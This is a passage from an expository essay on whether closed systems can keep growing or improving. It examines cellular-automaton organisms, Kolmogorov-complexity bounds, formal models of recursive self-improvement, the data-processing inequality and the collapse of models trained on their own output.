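Adams and colleagues compare three ways of changing the organism's rule:

| Variant | The organism's next rule | Environment |
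|---|---|---|
| State-dependent | Depends on its present row, its present rule and the environment's row | A ring with a fixed rule, from half to 2.5 times the organism's width |
| Environment-driven | Is the environment's row, read as a rule number | A ring of eight cells with a fixed rule |
| Random | Is the present rule after each bit flips with probability 1/2 | Random noise |

In the state-dependent variant, the program calculates each three-cell pattern's share of all the patterns in the organism's ring and in the environment's ring. If a pattern occurs in the organism and its share there is at least as large as in the environment, the program flips the rule's output for that pattern. In one example, only 101 meets this condition, so Rule 30 (00011110) becomes Rule 62 (00111110). The organism doesn't affect the environment in any variant.

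### How often the organisms were open-ended

Adams and colleagues tested organisms of three to seven cells from randomly chosen starting conditions. For a state-dependent organism as wide as its environment, the sample sizes in the 2016 preprint by Adams, Zenil and colleagues work out to about 26,000 runs at width 3 and 420,000 at width 7. The table gives the percentage of runs that showed both unbounded evolution and innovation.

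| Width | Limit, 2^w | State-dependent, equal widths | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.38 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

The environment-driven organisms did best up to width 6, but Adams and colleagues found no open-ended ones at width 8 or above. An environment of eight cells repeats within 256 steps, and usually much sooner, so the organism's sequence of rules does too. A wider environment would have too many possible rows to match one-to-one with the 256 rules, so the designer would have to change how the organism uses the environment.

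The random organisms fail for a different reason. When each bit flips with probability 1/2, the next rule is equally likely to be any of the 256. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0, and Rule 255 turns every cell to 1. A uniform row then stays uniform under every rule, because all its cells have identical neighbours. Each step therefore has at least a 1 in 128 chance of making the row permanently uniform, while each extra cell doubles the number of steps the organism must last. At width 7, the percentage in the table amounts to about two runs out of 420,000. It isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Adams and colleagues measured how long these rows took to become uniform, not how long they took to repeat.

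State-dependent organisms can use an environment of any width without a change in the procedure, and wider environments made open-ended runs more common:

| Width of the environment | Organism of 3 cells | 4 cells | 5 cells | 6 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the organism's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal to the organism's | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.41 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 times the organism's | 6.52 | 2.28 | 7.04 | 2.15 | 2.95 |
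| Twice the organism's | 10.81 | 2.94 | 7.50 | 2.64 | 4.39 |
| 2.5 times the organism's | 28.14 | 9.65 | 8.64 | 5.82 | 5.34 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that state-dependence is the only one of the three mechanisms that scales. The table's columns support this for wider environments, but its rows are less convincing. With the widest environments, the percentage falls from 28.14 to 5.34 as the organism grows, and with equal widths it varies erratically. Five small widths are too few to show what would happen at width 50.

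They also measured complexity by compressing each organism's history with a standard algorithm, since a simple history compresses well, and by changing one cell at the start to see how fast the difference spread. By both measures, open-ended runs tended to be more complex than the rest. State-dependent organisms mostly used rules that produce simple patterns when fixed, so the complexity came from the rule changes.

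Innovation was a weak test. In the preprint, more than 99.8% of the environment-driven and random organisms passed it at every width, as did 55% to 97% of state-dependent organisms with equally wide environments. Adams and colleagues recognise that this may make innovation look trivial, and suggest comparing organisms with a larger class of fixed rules. At width 3, there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, ways for a fixed rule of any kind to assign successors to the eight rows, and elementary rules cover at most 256 of them.

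### Does unbounded evolution need an environment?

Adams and colleagues argue that unbounded evolution is possible only when part of a system interacts with an environment outside that part. Their experiment could not establish this, because they compared the organisms only with fixed-rule automata. They left out closed automata that change their own rules, reasoning that those of Pavlic and colleagues can't run for more than 2^w steps before repeating. That limit applies because those automata compute the rule from the row alone. A closed automaton that also stores its rule can exceed that limit, just as the toy machine's data take six steps to repeat even though they have only four possible values.

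For example, the limit for a ring of three cells is 8. Rule 85 makes each cell the opposite of its right-hand neighbour, and Rule 15 makes it the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so each rule undoes the other. The automaton starts at 001 with Rule 85. It switches to Rule 15 when the row becomes 011, and back to Rule 85 when the row becomes 001.

| Rule in use | Rows |
|---|---|
| 85 | 001 → 101 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 |
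| 15 | 011 → 010 → 110 → 100 → 101 → 001 |

The rows repeat after ten steps. No fixed rule produces the same sequence, because 101 leads to 100 the first time and to 001 the second. The automaton therefore passes both tests, although it receives no outside input.

The definition allows any division into two interacting parts, so the stored rule could be counted as the row's environment. But "environment" would then mean only extra memory, which a closed system can have. The definition of unbounded evolution also treats the rule as part of the organism.

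A fairer limit for an organism that stores an eight-bit rule is 2^(w+8), the number of possible combinations of row and rule. At width 7, this is 32,768 steps instead of 128. An organism could take longer than this to repeat only with outside input, but the published percentages don't show whether any did. They do suggest that the environment mattered in these experiments, because no run exceeded even 2^w when the environment was half as wide as the organism, although the organism still stored its rule. A more direct test would remove the environment and keep the stored rule.

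In either deterministic variant, the organism and environment together form a closed system that must repeat. If both are seven cells wide in the state-dependent variant, they and the stored rule have 2^22 (about 4.2 million) possible states. Adams and colleagues found the recurrence times by running each system until the full combination of rows and rule repeated. Their "unbounded" organisms therefore all repeat eventually, except for the random ones, which need not follow a fixed cycle but end up with uniform rows. Unboundedness in this sense is much weaker than open-endedness, which *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* (Stock and Gorochowski, 2024) describes as the capacity to improve, produce novelty or become more complex without end.

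### The rule that changes the rules

In Adams and colleagues' model, the organism's rule changes, but the procedure that changes it is fixed, and so is the environment's rule. A single transition function F takes the organism's row, its rule and the environment's row to their next values. Ashby's argument therefore applies here too, even though Adams and colleagues present their changing rules as a radical departure from models with fixed laws.

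This also blurs the line they draw between trivial and non-trivial cases. A stretch of cells inside a larger Rule 30 automaton may keep producing new patterns for a long time, but they exclude it because the larger automaton's fixed rule explains its behaviour. A larger system with a fixed F also explains the behaviour of their organisms, although this F is not one of the 256 elementary rules.

Adams returned to the problem with Jacopin and other colleagues in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024). They point out that a system can easily produce new states, for example by counting, but it is much less clear how it could keep producing new rules from within. When people train a machine-learning model, for instance, a training method changes the model's rules, but people choose that method from outside.

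One proposal is to look for new rules in constraints that a system maintains by itself. For example, a living cell's membrane holds its contents together, and the contents maintain the membrane. While this lasts, the cell stays within a small subset of its possible states, where it appears to follow rules of its own. These rules would be new descriptions of what the underlying physics already does, so they would not change F. The proposal is also incomplete, because its examples don't explain how a system maintains its constraints.

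### Adaptations that no program can predict

A closed system with unlimited memory can run forever without repeating and still be uninteresting. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) ask when the complexity of a system's states can keep growing, so "bounded" here refers to complexity. They study deterministic systems that a computer can simulate. The environment may change over time, but it is also computable, so nothing enters from outside the simulation.

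Their first definition of open-ended evolution requires only that every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. If complexity is measured as Kolmogorov complexity, a program that lists all strings in order meets this definition. *Strong* open-ended evolution also requires that complexity never falls significantly.

Since random strings have high Kolmogorov complexity but no structure, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use other measures. One, *sophistication*, splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a program that captures the string's structure and data that have none, and counts only the program's length. A record of a million coin tosses has low sophistication because the program only has to print the data.

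A system is called *adapted* at a given time if a short program can compute the environment from the system's state. If a system is adapted infinitely often and its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, then no program can compute when the adaptations occur, or even list infinitely many of those times.

Suppose a program could compute the time of the ith adaptation. A second program could then take i, run the system until that time and output the state. This second program would capture the structure of every adapted state, with i as the only data. When i looks random, the second program and i together are close to the shortest description of the state, so the state's sophistication is at most the length of this fixed program plus a term that grows extremely slowly. Such values of i keep occurring, so complexity keeps falling back and the evolution is not strongly open-ended.

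The same argument applies to a closed system's complete history, because a program can easily list the times 1, 2, 3 and so on. By these measures, complexity can grow steadily only in a selection of states that no program can pick out.

The theorem gives a necessary condition but does not show that any computable system meets it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues offer only one example, based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in which programs evolve to run for as long as possible before they halt. Choosing the best mutation requires determining which programs will eventually halt, which, as they acknowledge, means solving the halting problem. No computer can therefore run the example exactly, and a machine that received the answers from outside would no longer be closed.

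## How much information can a closed system add to itself?

A closed system can keep entering new states forever and still gain almost no information. "Bounded" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. If the closed system is deterministic, the K of its state can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

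### Describing a state by its step number

To reproduce the state of such a system after t steps, one needs only the starting state, the transition function F and the number t. A short program can take s(0), apply F to it t times and print the result. Therefore

K(s(t)) ≤ K(s(0), F) + K(t) + c,

where c is the length of that short program. The first term and c never change, so any growth has to come from K(t).

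Writing the number of steps t in binary takes about log₂ t bits. To show where the number ends, the description first gives its number of digits. A trillion has 40 binary digits, and 40 itself has 6. Writing each of those 6 digits twice, then adding 01 as an end mark, takes 14 bits. A trillion steps therefore add at most 40 + 14 = 54 bits.

| Steps | Binary digits | Overhead | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
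| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 million | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| 10^44 | 147 | 18 | 165 |

By comparison, a gigabyte of coin tosses has a complexity of about 8 billion bits. If a closed program fills a gigabyte of blank memory over a trillion steps, the result may look just as disordered, but its complexity exceeds that of the program and F by at most about 54 bits plus c.

The bound is only an upper limit. A system that erases its memory loses complexity, and a step number with a short description, such as 10^12, adds less than its neighbours do. But a simple counter comes close to the bound. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, so at least one of the counter's first 2^m numbers has a complexity of m bits or more.

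The logarithmic term settled a dispute on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system also gets better at improving itself. One was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Peter de Blanc replied with a machine that outputs a copy of itself with its model number raised by one. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some machine must eventually build one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the counterexample and gave the correct limit, which is that the output's complexity is at most the sum of the function's complexity, the input's complexity and a small constant.

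Even if each copy can add a constant, a trillion copies can't add a trillion times as much, because the first machine and the number of copies are enough to describe the last copy. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* also leaves out the logarithmic term when it claims that no closed system can increase its Kolmogorov complexity.

The essay points out that a part can be more complex than the whole. The laws of physics might fit into 500 bits and describe the entire universe, but a program that prints only the Earth would also have to specify where the Earth is. Similarly, a few lines of code can list every 1,000-bit string, although most of those strings have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A closed system can't use this to escape the bound, because if it picks out one string by itself, its starting state, F and the step at which it made the choice describe that string.

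### Why self-rewriting makes no difference

The derivation does not distinguish between program bits and data bits in the state s. The modifiable program p is part of s, so a simulation that applies F makes every rewrite at the same step as the original system, and the description needs no extra bits to specify the rewrites.

Denis (2008), in *Re: A model of RSI*, goes further and calls self-rewriting "only an illusion". His example is a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and keeps a list of its remaining moves. An observer could regard the list as a program that keeps changing, but would then be watching the wrong program. Mahoney agreed that code and data can't be distinguished.

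This argument, like Ashby's, is correct about F. But a rewrite can still change what the system does next and how fast it does it. Denis defines self-improvement as finding a solution that uses less time and memory, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure either one.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

Mahoney also drafted a formal model of RSI. In a message that Denis quotes, he stipulates that RSI uses no external information that was unavailable at the start, so his model is about closed systems. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, summarises the definitions:

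- A *goal* is a function G that gives each whole number a score. Let P(t) be the number that program P outputs on input t within t steps, or 0 if it has not halted by then. P has the goal G if, from some time on, the score G(P(t)) never falls and always rises again eventually.
- Q *improves on* P if both have the goal G and, roughly speaking, Q scores higher in the same time.
- An *improving sequence* is an endless series of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃, …, in which each improves on the one before.
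- P₁ is an *RSI program* if each program in such a sequence outputs the next when it receives the special input −1.

Mahoney proves that the complexity of Pₙ grows at most in proportion to log n. Pₙ can be described by giving P₁ and the number of runs, n − 1, because each program outputs the next one when run on −1. Since n counts generations, a generation that takes a year to compute adds no more to the bound than one that takes a second.

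Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is true if knowledge means Kolmogorov complexity, but the score can still rise without limit. For example, let G(x) = x, so larger numbers score higher. Program Pᵢ outputs i × t on input t, and on input −1 it prints its own text with i + 1 in place of i. Given the same, sufficiently large t, the millionth program scores a million times as much as the first. The two programs differ only in i, which takes at most 20 binary digits to write.

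This program learns nothing, and Mahoney himself called the example "rather trivial." But it satisfies the definitions, so a limit on complexity does not imply a limit on the score.

### What the fixed-architecture theorem adds

Hegelich and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that keeps replacing its formal theory. Let Hₙ be its history up to the nth replacement, meaning the list of theories T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ. If the system has a fixed start and a fixed, computable F, and receives nothing from outside, then

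K(Hₙ) ≤ K(F, s(0)) + 2 log₂ n + O(1).

The proof uses a program that runs the system from the start, prints each theory as it appears and stops after the nth replacement. The 2 log₂ n term is the length of a simpler, slightly longer encoding of n that marks where n ends.

Hegelich and colleagues then assume that an open-ended system has *persistent algorithmic novelty*, meaning that each new theory must contain at least c bits of information, plus a logarithmic allowance, that all the earlier theories together don't provide. It follows that K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + cn. This lower bound grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds the closed system's upper bound, which grows like log n. No closed system of this kind can therefore satisfy the assumption. If c is 1 and the constant terms place the upper bound 1,000 bits above the lower one at the start, the contradiction appears at the 1,020th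 replacement.

The upper bound comes from the simple derivation, with replacements in place of steps. The theorem extends it to systems that add information only occasionally. Such a system may go through long runs of replacements that add nothing, but it can't keep its average gain per replacement above any fixed positive amount. The bound covers the whole history, so a theory can be simpler than the one it replaced. The theorem does not show that useful growth requires persistent novelty, which is an assumption about what open-ended intelligence should be.

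Hegelich and colleagues conclude that at least one of four things must change over time: the system's language, its transition rules, the external information available to it, or its description of itself. But in a closed system, the language, the self-description and any rules the system can change are parts of its state, and F determines how they change. The bound already covers them, so only external information can take the system past it.

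Connecting finitely many finite agents does not help, because the group is again a fixed system. A shared memory of unlimited size removes the limit on the number of states, but blank memory adds no information. If nothing else enters, the agents and their memory form a closed system, and the complexity of its history grows only logarithmically with time. One agent can learn things from another that it could not have worked out from its own description, but over its whole life it can't receive more information than the group's starting description contains, apart from the logarithmic term.

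### Does greater ability need greater complexity?

One argument against closed self-improvement rests on this bound and on the premise that a more capable program must be more complex. If both were true, a closed system could hardly improve.

The second premise is false in general. Suppose one program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measured positions and joining them with straight lines. Another calculates the curve from the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is shorter and more accurate. Conversely, *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that adding "a bucket of random bits" to a system would raise its complexity without making it better at mathematics.

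The premise does hold for a program that is the simplest possible at its level of ability, since any better program would have to be more complex. But programmers have no reason to expect their first version to be the simplest at its level, and a system that starts above the minimum can improve without becoming more complex.

Complexity does limit some abilities. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. So no predictor can succeed on every sequence whose complexity is slightly greater than its own. A closed system can raise this limit by only about log t.

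*Complexity and Intelligence* discusses a similar ceiling for programs that decide whether other programs halt. A solver can't be right about all programs up to a size much larger than its own complexity. Yudkowsky expects real solvers to fall far short of this limit, and writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. A closed system may therefore have a lot of room to improve even if its ceiling hardly moves.

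### What computing time can buy

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned to play Go by playing against itself. If it took its random choices from a stored list, no outside information would enter during training. The version after 10^20 games would then have almost the same complexity as the version after one game, because the same code produces both and the number of games has only 67 binary digits. But someone who wanted a strong opponent without waiting for more training would need the later version.

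A closed system can gain in the same way by storing answers that took a long time to compute. For example, the chess program from earlier could fill a table with the results of a billion endgame positions, each a win, a draw or a loss. The table would have roughly the complexity of the rules of chess and the code that fills it, while an arbitrary table of that size would have a complexity of about 1.6 billion bits. The program could then judge each of these positions with one look-up, when before it might have needed hours.

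Yampolskiy offers a proof that such gains are impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewrite was part of the program's own operation, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually". It does not rule out that a program could rewrite itself to do more within an hour. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this type of argument to saying that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

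The essay's example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a civilisation spreads between galaxies and studies mathematics for trillions of years. All of the civilisation's discoveries together count as 400 bits. A single human brain is far more complex by this measure, but the civilisation would be much better at mathematics.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, a measure that does account for computation time. A string's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most a set number of bits longer than the shortest such program. This length limit excludes programs that are fast only because they contain the string.

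| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A billion zeros | Low | Low |
| A billion coin tosses | High | Low |
| The finished endgame table | Low | Probably high |

Coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program prints them directly. The endgame table is deep if every short program that generates it has to do most of the chess analysis. This is probably the case, but nobody has ruled out a short program that fills the table quickly.

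Bennett also proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, a result known as the slow-growth law. In t steps, a closed system that starts from a shallow state can add only about log t bits of complexity, but it may add depth of up to roughly t steps. Depth does not guarantee usefulness, since a long, pointless calculation can also produce a deep string.

How much speed a closed system can gain depends on the task. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a compiler that optimises programs for speed and is then applied to its own code. He suggests it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. Those figures would make it about 24% faster in total. By contrast, *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) reports simulations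 of a restricted class of self-improving systems whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of candidates they had to search. For a trillion candidates, a logarithmic search takes some constant multiple of 40 steps, whereas checking them one by one can take a trillion.

A closed system must also judge its own progress. Mahoney (2008), in another message titled *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, suggested tests that are hard to pass but easy to check, such as factorising large numbers. In one version, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. Mahoney saw that this process would end once the agents had solved chess completely. Factorising could continue indefinitely because the numbers can always get larger. But nobody has proved that any such easy-to-check problem is hard, and even a problem that is hard in general has many easy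 cases. Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

That conclusion seems too strong. A program can make a factorising problem by multiplying two large primes, and multiplying them is much easier than recovering them from the product by any method now known for ordinary computers. If a system found a fast method, these problems would no longer test much, but the system would have improved.

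### Where Ando's unbounded growth comes from

*When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) seems to contradict the logarithmic bound. Ando presents a model called Noise-to-Meaning Recursive Self-Improvement and claims that an AI agent's "internal complexity will grow without bound" once the agent feeds its outputs back as inputs and passes a certain threshold.

The agent has a context C, such as the text that a language model has in front of it. At each step, a function Ψ turns some noise n and the present context into a message m, and an update rule U adds the message to the context:

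m = Ψ(n, C), then C′ = U(C, m).

Ando's first theorem states that the context never settles if three conditions hold: the noise is random, different noise always gives different messages, and each update overwrites a fixed part of the context. A context can meet these conditions without growing. In his own example, the context is a single bit that a new random bit replaces at every step, so it never settles but has only two possible values.

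The growth theorem concerns the size of the context, written ‖C‖, and a measure Ω of the information in a message. It assumes that

- whenever ‖C‖ is above a threshold Γ, the next message has Ω(m) > Γ;
- every update makes the context larger by at least δ × Ω(m), for some fixed δ > 0.

Once the context is above the threshold, each step therefore enlarges it by more than δ × Γ. With δ = 0.1 and Γ = 10, it grows by more than 1 per step, so its size has no upper limit. The proof is correct, but the second assumption already states that the context grows, and the first only keeps the increases from shrinking towards zero.

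The theorem also requires unlimited memory. Ando shows that a context with a maximum size W fills up, loses its oldest entries and fills up again. A growing context also takes more computation. In standard attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the parts of its context to one another, computation rises with the square of the context's length, so a context ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation per step.

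The quantity that grows need not be information in any useful sense. One of Ando's choices for Ω is *compression gain*, the number of bits that a standard compression program saves on the message. A message of a million zeros has a very high gain, and a random message has almost none. Ando's claim that every non-empty message has a gain of at least 1 bit can't be right, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless compressor can shorten every n-bit string.

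An agent that adds the same long row of zeros to its context at every step meets both assumptions of the growth theorem without any randomness. This example also conflicts with Ando's claim that the context stays bounded when a deterministic agent always produces the same message. His proof assumes a context that the update leaves unchanged, and no such context exists if the update adds text to the end.

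The source of the noise determines whether Kolmogorov complexity grows too. Ando describes the noise as based on the agent's own previous outputs, but the proof of his first theorem treats it as a series of independent random draws. The difference is large if an agent adds one bit per step for a trillion steps:

| What the agent adds | Length of the context | Complexity gained, at most |
|---|---|---|
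| Zeros | 1 trillion bits | About 54 bits |
| Pseudorandom bits computed from a stored seed | 1 trillion bits | About 54 bits |
| New coin tosses from outside | 1 trillion bits | About 1 trillion bits |

The first two agents are closed, so the logarithmic bound applies to them. The third gains much more complexity, but only from external input.

The growth theorem for Ando's model contains no goal, test or utility function, so it can't show that an agent improves, although *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)* (2025) cites the model as proof that an agent can trigger "unbounded improvement". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a change counts as an improvement only relative to some criterion, and that a model trained to reproduce its own outputs has no criterion beyond matching what it already does.

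## What does external input supply that computation cannot?

A closed system can compute for a trillion steps and still contain no more information about the outside world than it did at the start. "Bounded" here refers to mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the system's state reduces uncertainty about an outside fact X. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this, because it counts all the information in a state, whatever that information is about.

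### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a key is in one of 256 boxes, all equally likely. Identifying the box takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits. A system starts with a note that narrows the choice to one row of 32 boxes, so it has 3 bits and lacks 5. Without further input, those 32 boxes remain equally likely, no matter how long the system thinks or how it rewrites its reasoning program.

The general result is the *data-processing inequality*. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. Let D be the data a system has received and Z anything it computes from them. Z may also depend on chance, but it depends on X only through D. Then

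I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I is mutual information. To prove this, count what D and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows D. It is zero because Z has no source of information about X other than D. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, Z can't contain more information about X than D does. In a closed system, D can be the starting state and Z any later state, including every rewritten program.

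Computation can lose information. If the system remembers only whether the row's number is odd or even, its 3 bits of information shrink to 1. The system also has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the right box, but the guess adds no information, because the system might equally have made it if the key had been elsewhere in the row.

### Five questions or 31 guesses

Someone can supply the missing 5 bits by answering five yes-or-no questions. The answer to "Is it in the left half of the row?" leaves 16 of the 32 boxes, and the next four answers leave 8, 4, 2 and 1. Four answers can't always be enough, because they have only 16 possible combinations.

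A checker that only confirms or rejects one box at a time helps much less. The system may need as many as 31 guesses, and needs about 16.5 on average. The first guess provides only 0.2 bits on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proves more general versions of these limits. A learner has to identify a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher for its answers on chosen inputs. If the learner has a list of inputs that tells N candidate rules apart, N − 1 questions are always enough. For one family of 2^r rules, r well-chosen questions are the minimum needed. With r = 5, that family has 32 rules, so the general upper limit is 31 questions, while the minimum is 5.

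In that family, a rule adds up certain binary digits of the input and answers 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose inputs have three digits and the hidden rule adds the first two. The learner asks about 110, 101 and 011, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that looks only at the third digit would give the same answers, so the learner can't tell which rule is right. The third question was wasted because the learner could have worked out its answer from the first two answers. Asking about 100, 010 and 001 would have identified the rule. Outside input therefore adds no information if the system could already have predicted it.

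### What can enter

A system can also toss coins, which count as external input even if the coin is built into the machine. Recording the tosses raises complexity, but the tosses don't depend on where the key is, so the record adds no information about its location. If R is the record, then I(X; D, R) = I(X; D). Pseudorandom bits from a stored seed don't help either.

Randomness can still help a system search. Li and colleagues describe successful training on generated data as a loop in which random sampling produces varied candidates and an outside signal selects among them. They hold that neither is enough alone. That is true of a model that would otherwise repeat one answer, but a system can also produce variety by working through a list, such as by trying the boxes in order.

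The different kinds of input have different effects:

| What enters | Example | Information about the key | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observation | A photograph of the inside of 16 of the 32 boxes | 1 bit or 5 bits | May reveal facts nobody asked about |
| A verdict on a proposal | "Not box 17" | 0.2 bits on average for the first guess | Can select between rewrites |
| Randomness | A coin toss | None | Raises complexity and varies the search |
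| An oracle's answer | Whether a certain program halts | None, unless the program depends on the key | May settle a question that the system could not |
| More hardware | A blank disk | None | Allows more states and longer computations |

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some kind, even a kind that no program can answer in general, such as whether a given program halts. Whether a program halts is a mathematical fact, so the oracle's answer needn't contain any information about the world.

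### How a Gödel machine turns inputs into theorems

A Gödel machine can use all of these, but its proofs need them as theorems. The state2theorem instruction adds a theorem that gives the contents of the input string, *x*, at a certain time.

That theorem is only about bits in memory, and the machine needs its axioms about the environment to connect those bits to the world. Suppose eight bits of *x* hold the reading of a fuel gauge, and an axiom states that the gauge is accurate. If the bits were 00000101 at cycle 9,000, the machine can prove that the tank held 5 litres. With its reward axioms, it may then prove that it should refuel before doing anything else. If the original axioms allow any amount of fuel, the machine could not prove this from them alone.

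Some tasks require no such observations. One of Schmidhuber's examples asks the machine to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture as fast as possible. In another, the machine starts with a map of points and distances and has a limited time to find the shortest round tour it can. The reward depends on the length of the tour, which the machine can calculate. Neither answer depends on outside facts, though the machine may lack the time to find it or, for Goldbach's conjecture, a strong enough axiom.

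His fuel-seeking robot, by contrast, has to find hidden petrol depots in a partly unknown environment, and its reward grows with the time it survives. The robot may assume that environments that are hard to compute are unlikely, which helps it generalise from what it has seen. But two environments that are equally easy to compute can have their depots in different places, and the robot can't prove which one it is in without looking.

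### Information that a system has but cannot use

The system could only narrow the search to 32 boxes by thinking, because its note contained only 3 bits about the key. Suppose it also holds an encrypted message that names the box, which it can decrypt by factorising a large number. The system has all 8 bits from the start, even if the calculation takes a year. Mutual information is the same before and after the calculation, although the system can open the right box only afterwards.

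In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Hector Zenil and two co-authors use the data-processing inequality to argue that no procedure can learn more about an unknown mechanism than its observations and background knowledge contain. They add that a learner with limited time can't use all of that information, so more computation can make more of it usable.

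Their example is a list of n digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position is the fact to be learned. The full list determines the answer, but a learner that has time to inspect only b digits gains, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

With 256 digits, a learner that inspects 128 gains 4.5 bits on average. Half the time it finds the 1 and gains all 8 bits, and otherwise it rules out half the positions and gains 1 bit. Inspecting 192 digits of the same list gives an average of 6.5 bits, and inspecting 255 gives all 8.

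Zenil and his co-authors conclude that the inequality can't be used to identify the best learning method, because every method obeys it. It also can't be used to show that a closed system has nothing left to gain. They similarly warn that built-in preferences for simple explanations, such as the robot's, change the order in which a learner considers explanations but are not a continuing source of observations.

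### Models trained on their own output

Li and colleagues apply the inequality to language models that learn from text they have generated. Let X be whatever determines which answers are correct, and Zₜ the model after t rounds of training. Zₜ generates data, and the next model, Zₜ₊₁, trains on them. If nothing else enters, then

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

With an outside signal S, such as the results of running the model's code, the limit rises to I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ). The added term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model already contains.

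Li and colleagues infer that generated data improve a model only if an outside signal shapes the loop. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because accuracy can rise without an increase in information. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98% of the time. Training the model to give the majority answer can therefore raise its accuracy on that question to about 98% without any outside signal. If its accuracy starts at 40%, the same procedure lowers it to about 2%. The overall effect depends on how many questions of each kind there are, and once the model always gives its majority answer, repeating the procedure brings no further gain.

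*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is consistent with this. It used R-Zero, in which a "Questioner" model writes problems and a "Solver" model answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the answer key, whether or not it is right. The experiment ran for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

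To detect the problem early, Wang and colleagues fitted a small language model to each round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This "learnable information gain" reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the text, gave no clear signal. They report the same pattern for five other methods, and propose stopping training when the gain stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row.

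Their measure captures how unfamiliar the new text is, not its mutual information with X. It is useful as an alarm, but random gibberish would also score high, so a high value doesn't show that the model is learning anything true.

Li and colleagues observed another failure in a model that judged whether responses followed a user's requirements. The model had to infer the requirements itself and was then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same. Li and colleagues give no figures and present the decline as what the inequality predicts. But the inequality only rules out a gain in information, so the judge could have stayed as good as it was, and the decline must come from how it was sampled and trained.

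Sampling alone can cause such losses. Zenil and his co-authors analyse a simple model in which each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the last. Rare outputs are sometimes left out of the sample, and then they never return. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, therefore falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. With samples of 100, it halves in about 69 generations.

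Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, tested a similar loop on image generators that learned to draw handwritten digits. After 60 generations without outside input, they produced only blurs. When 20% of the training target came from what Chen calls an "entropy reservoir", the digits remained recognisable. The generators' training scores stayed good even as the images degenerated, and only a separate, fixed classifier revealed the problem.

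### What counts as outside the loop

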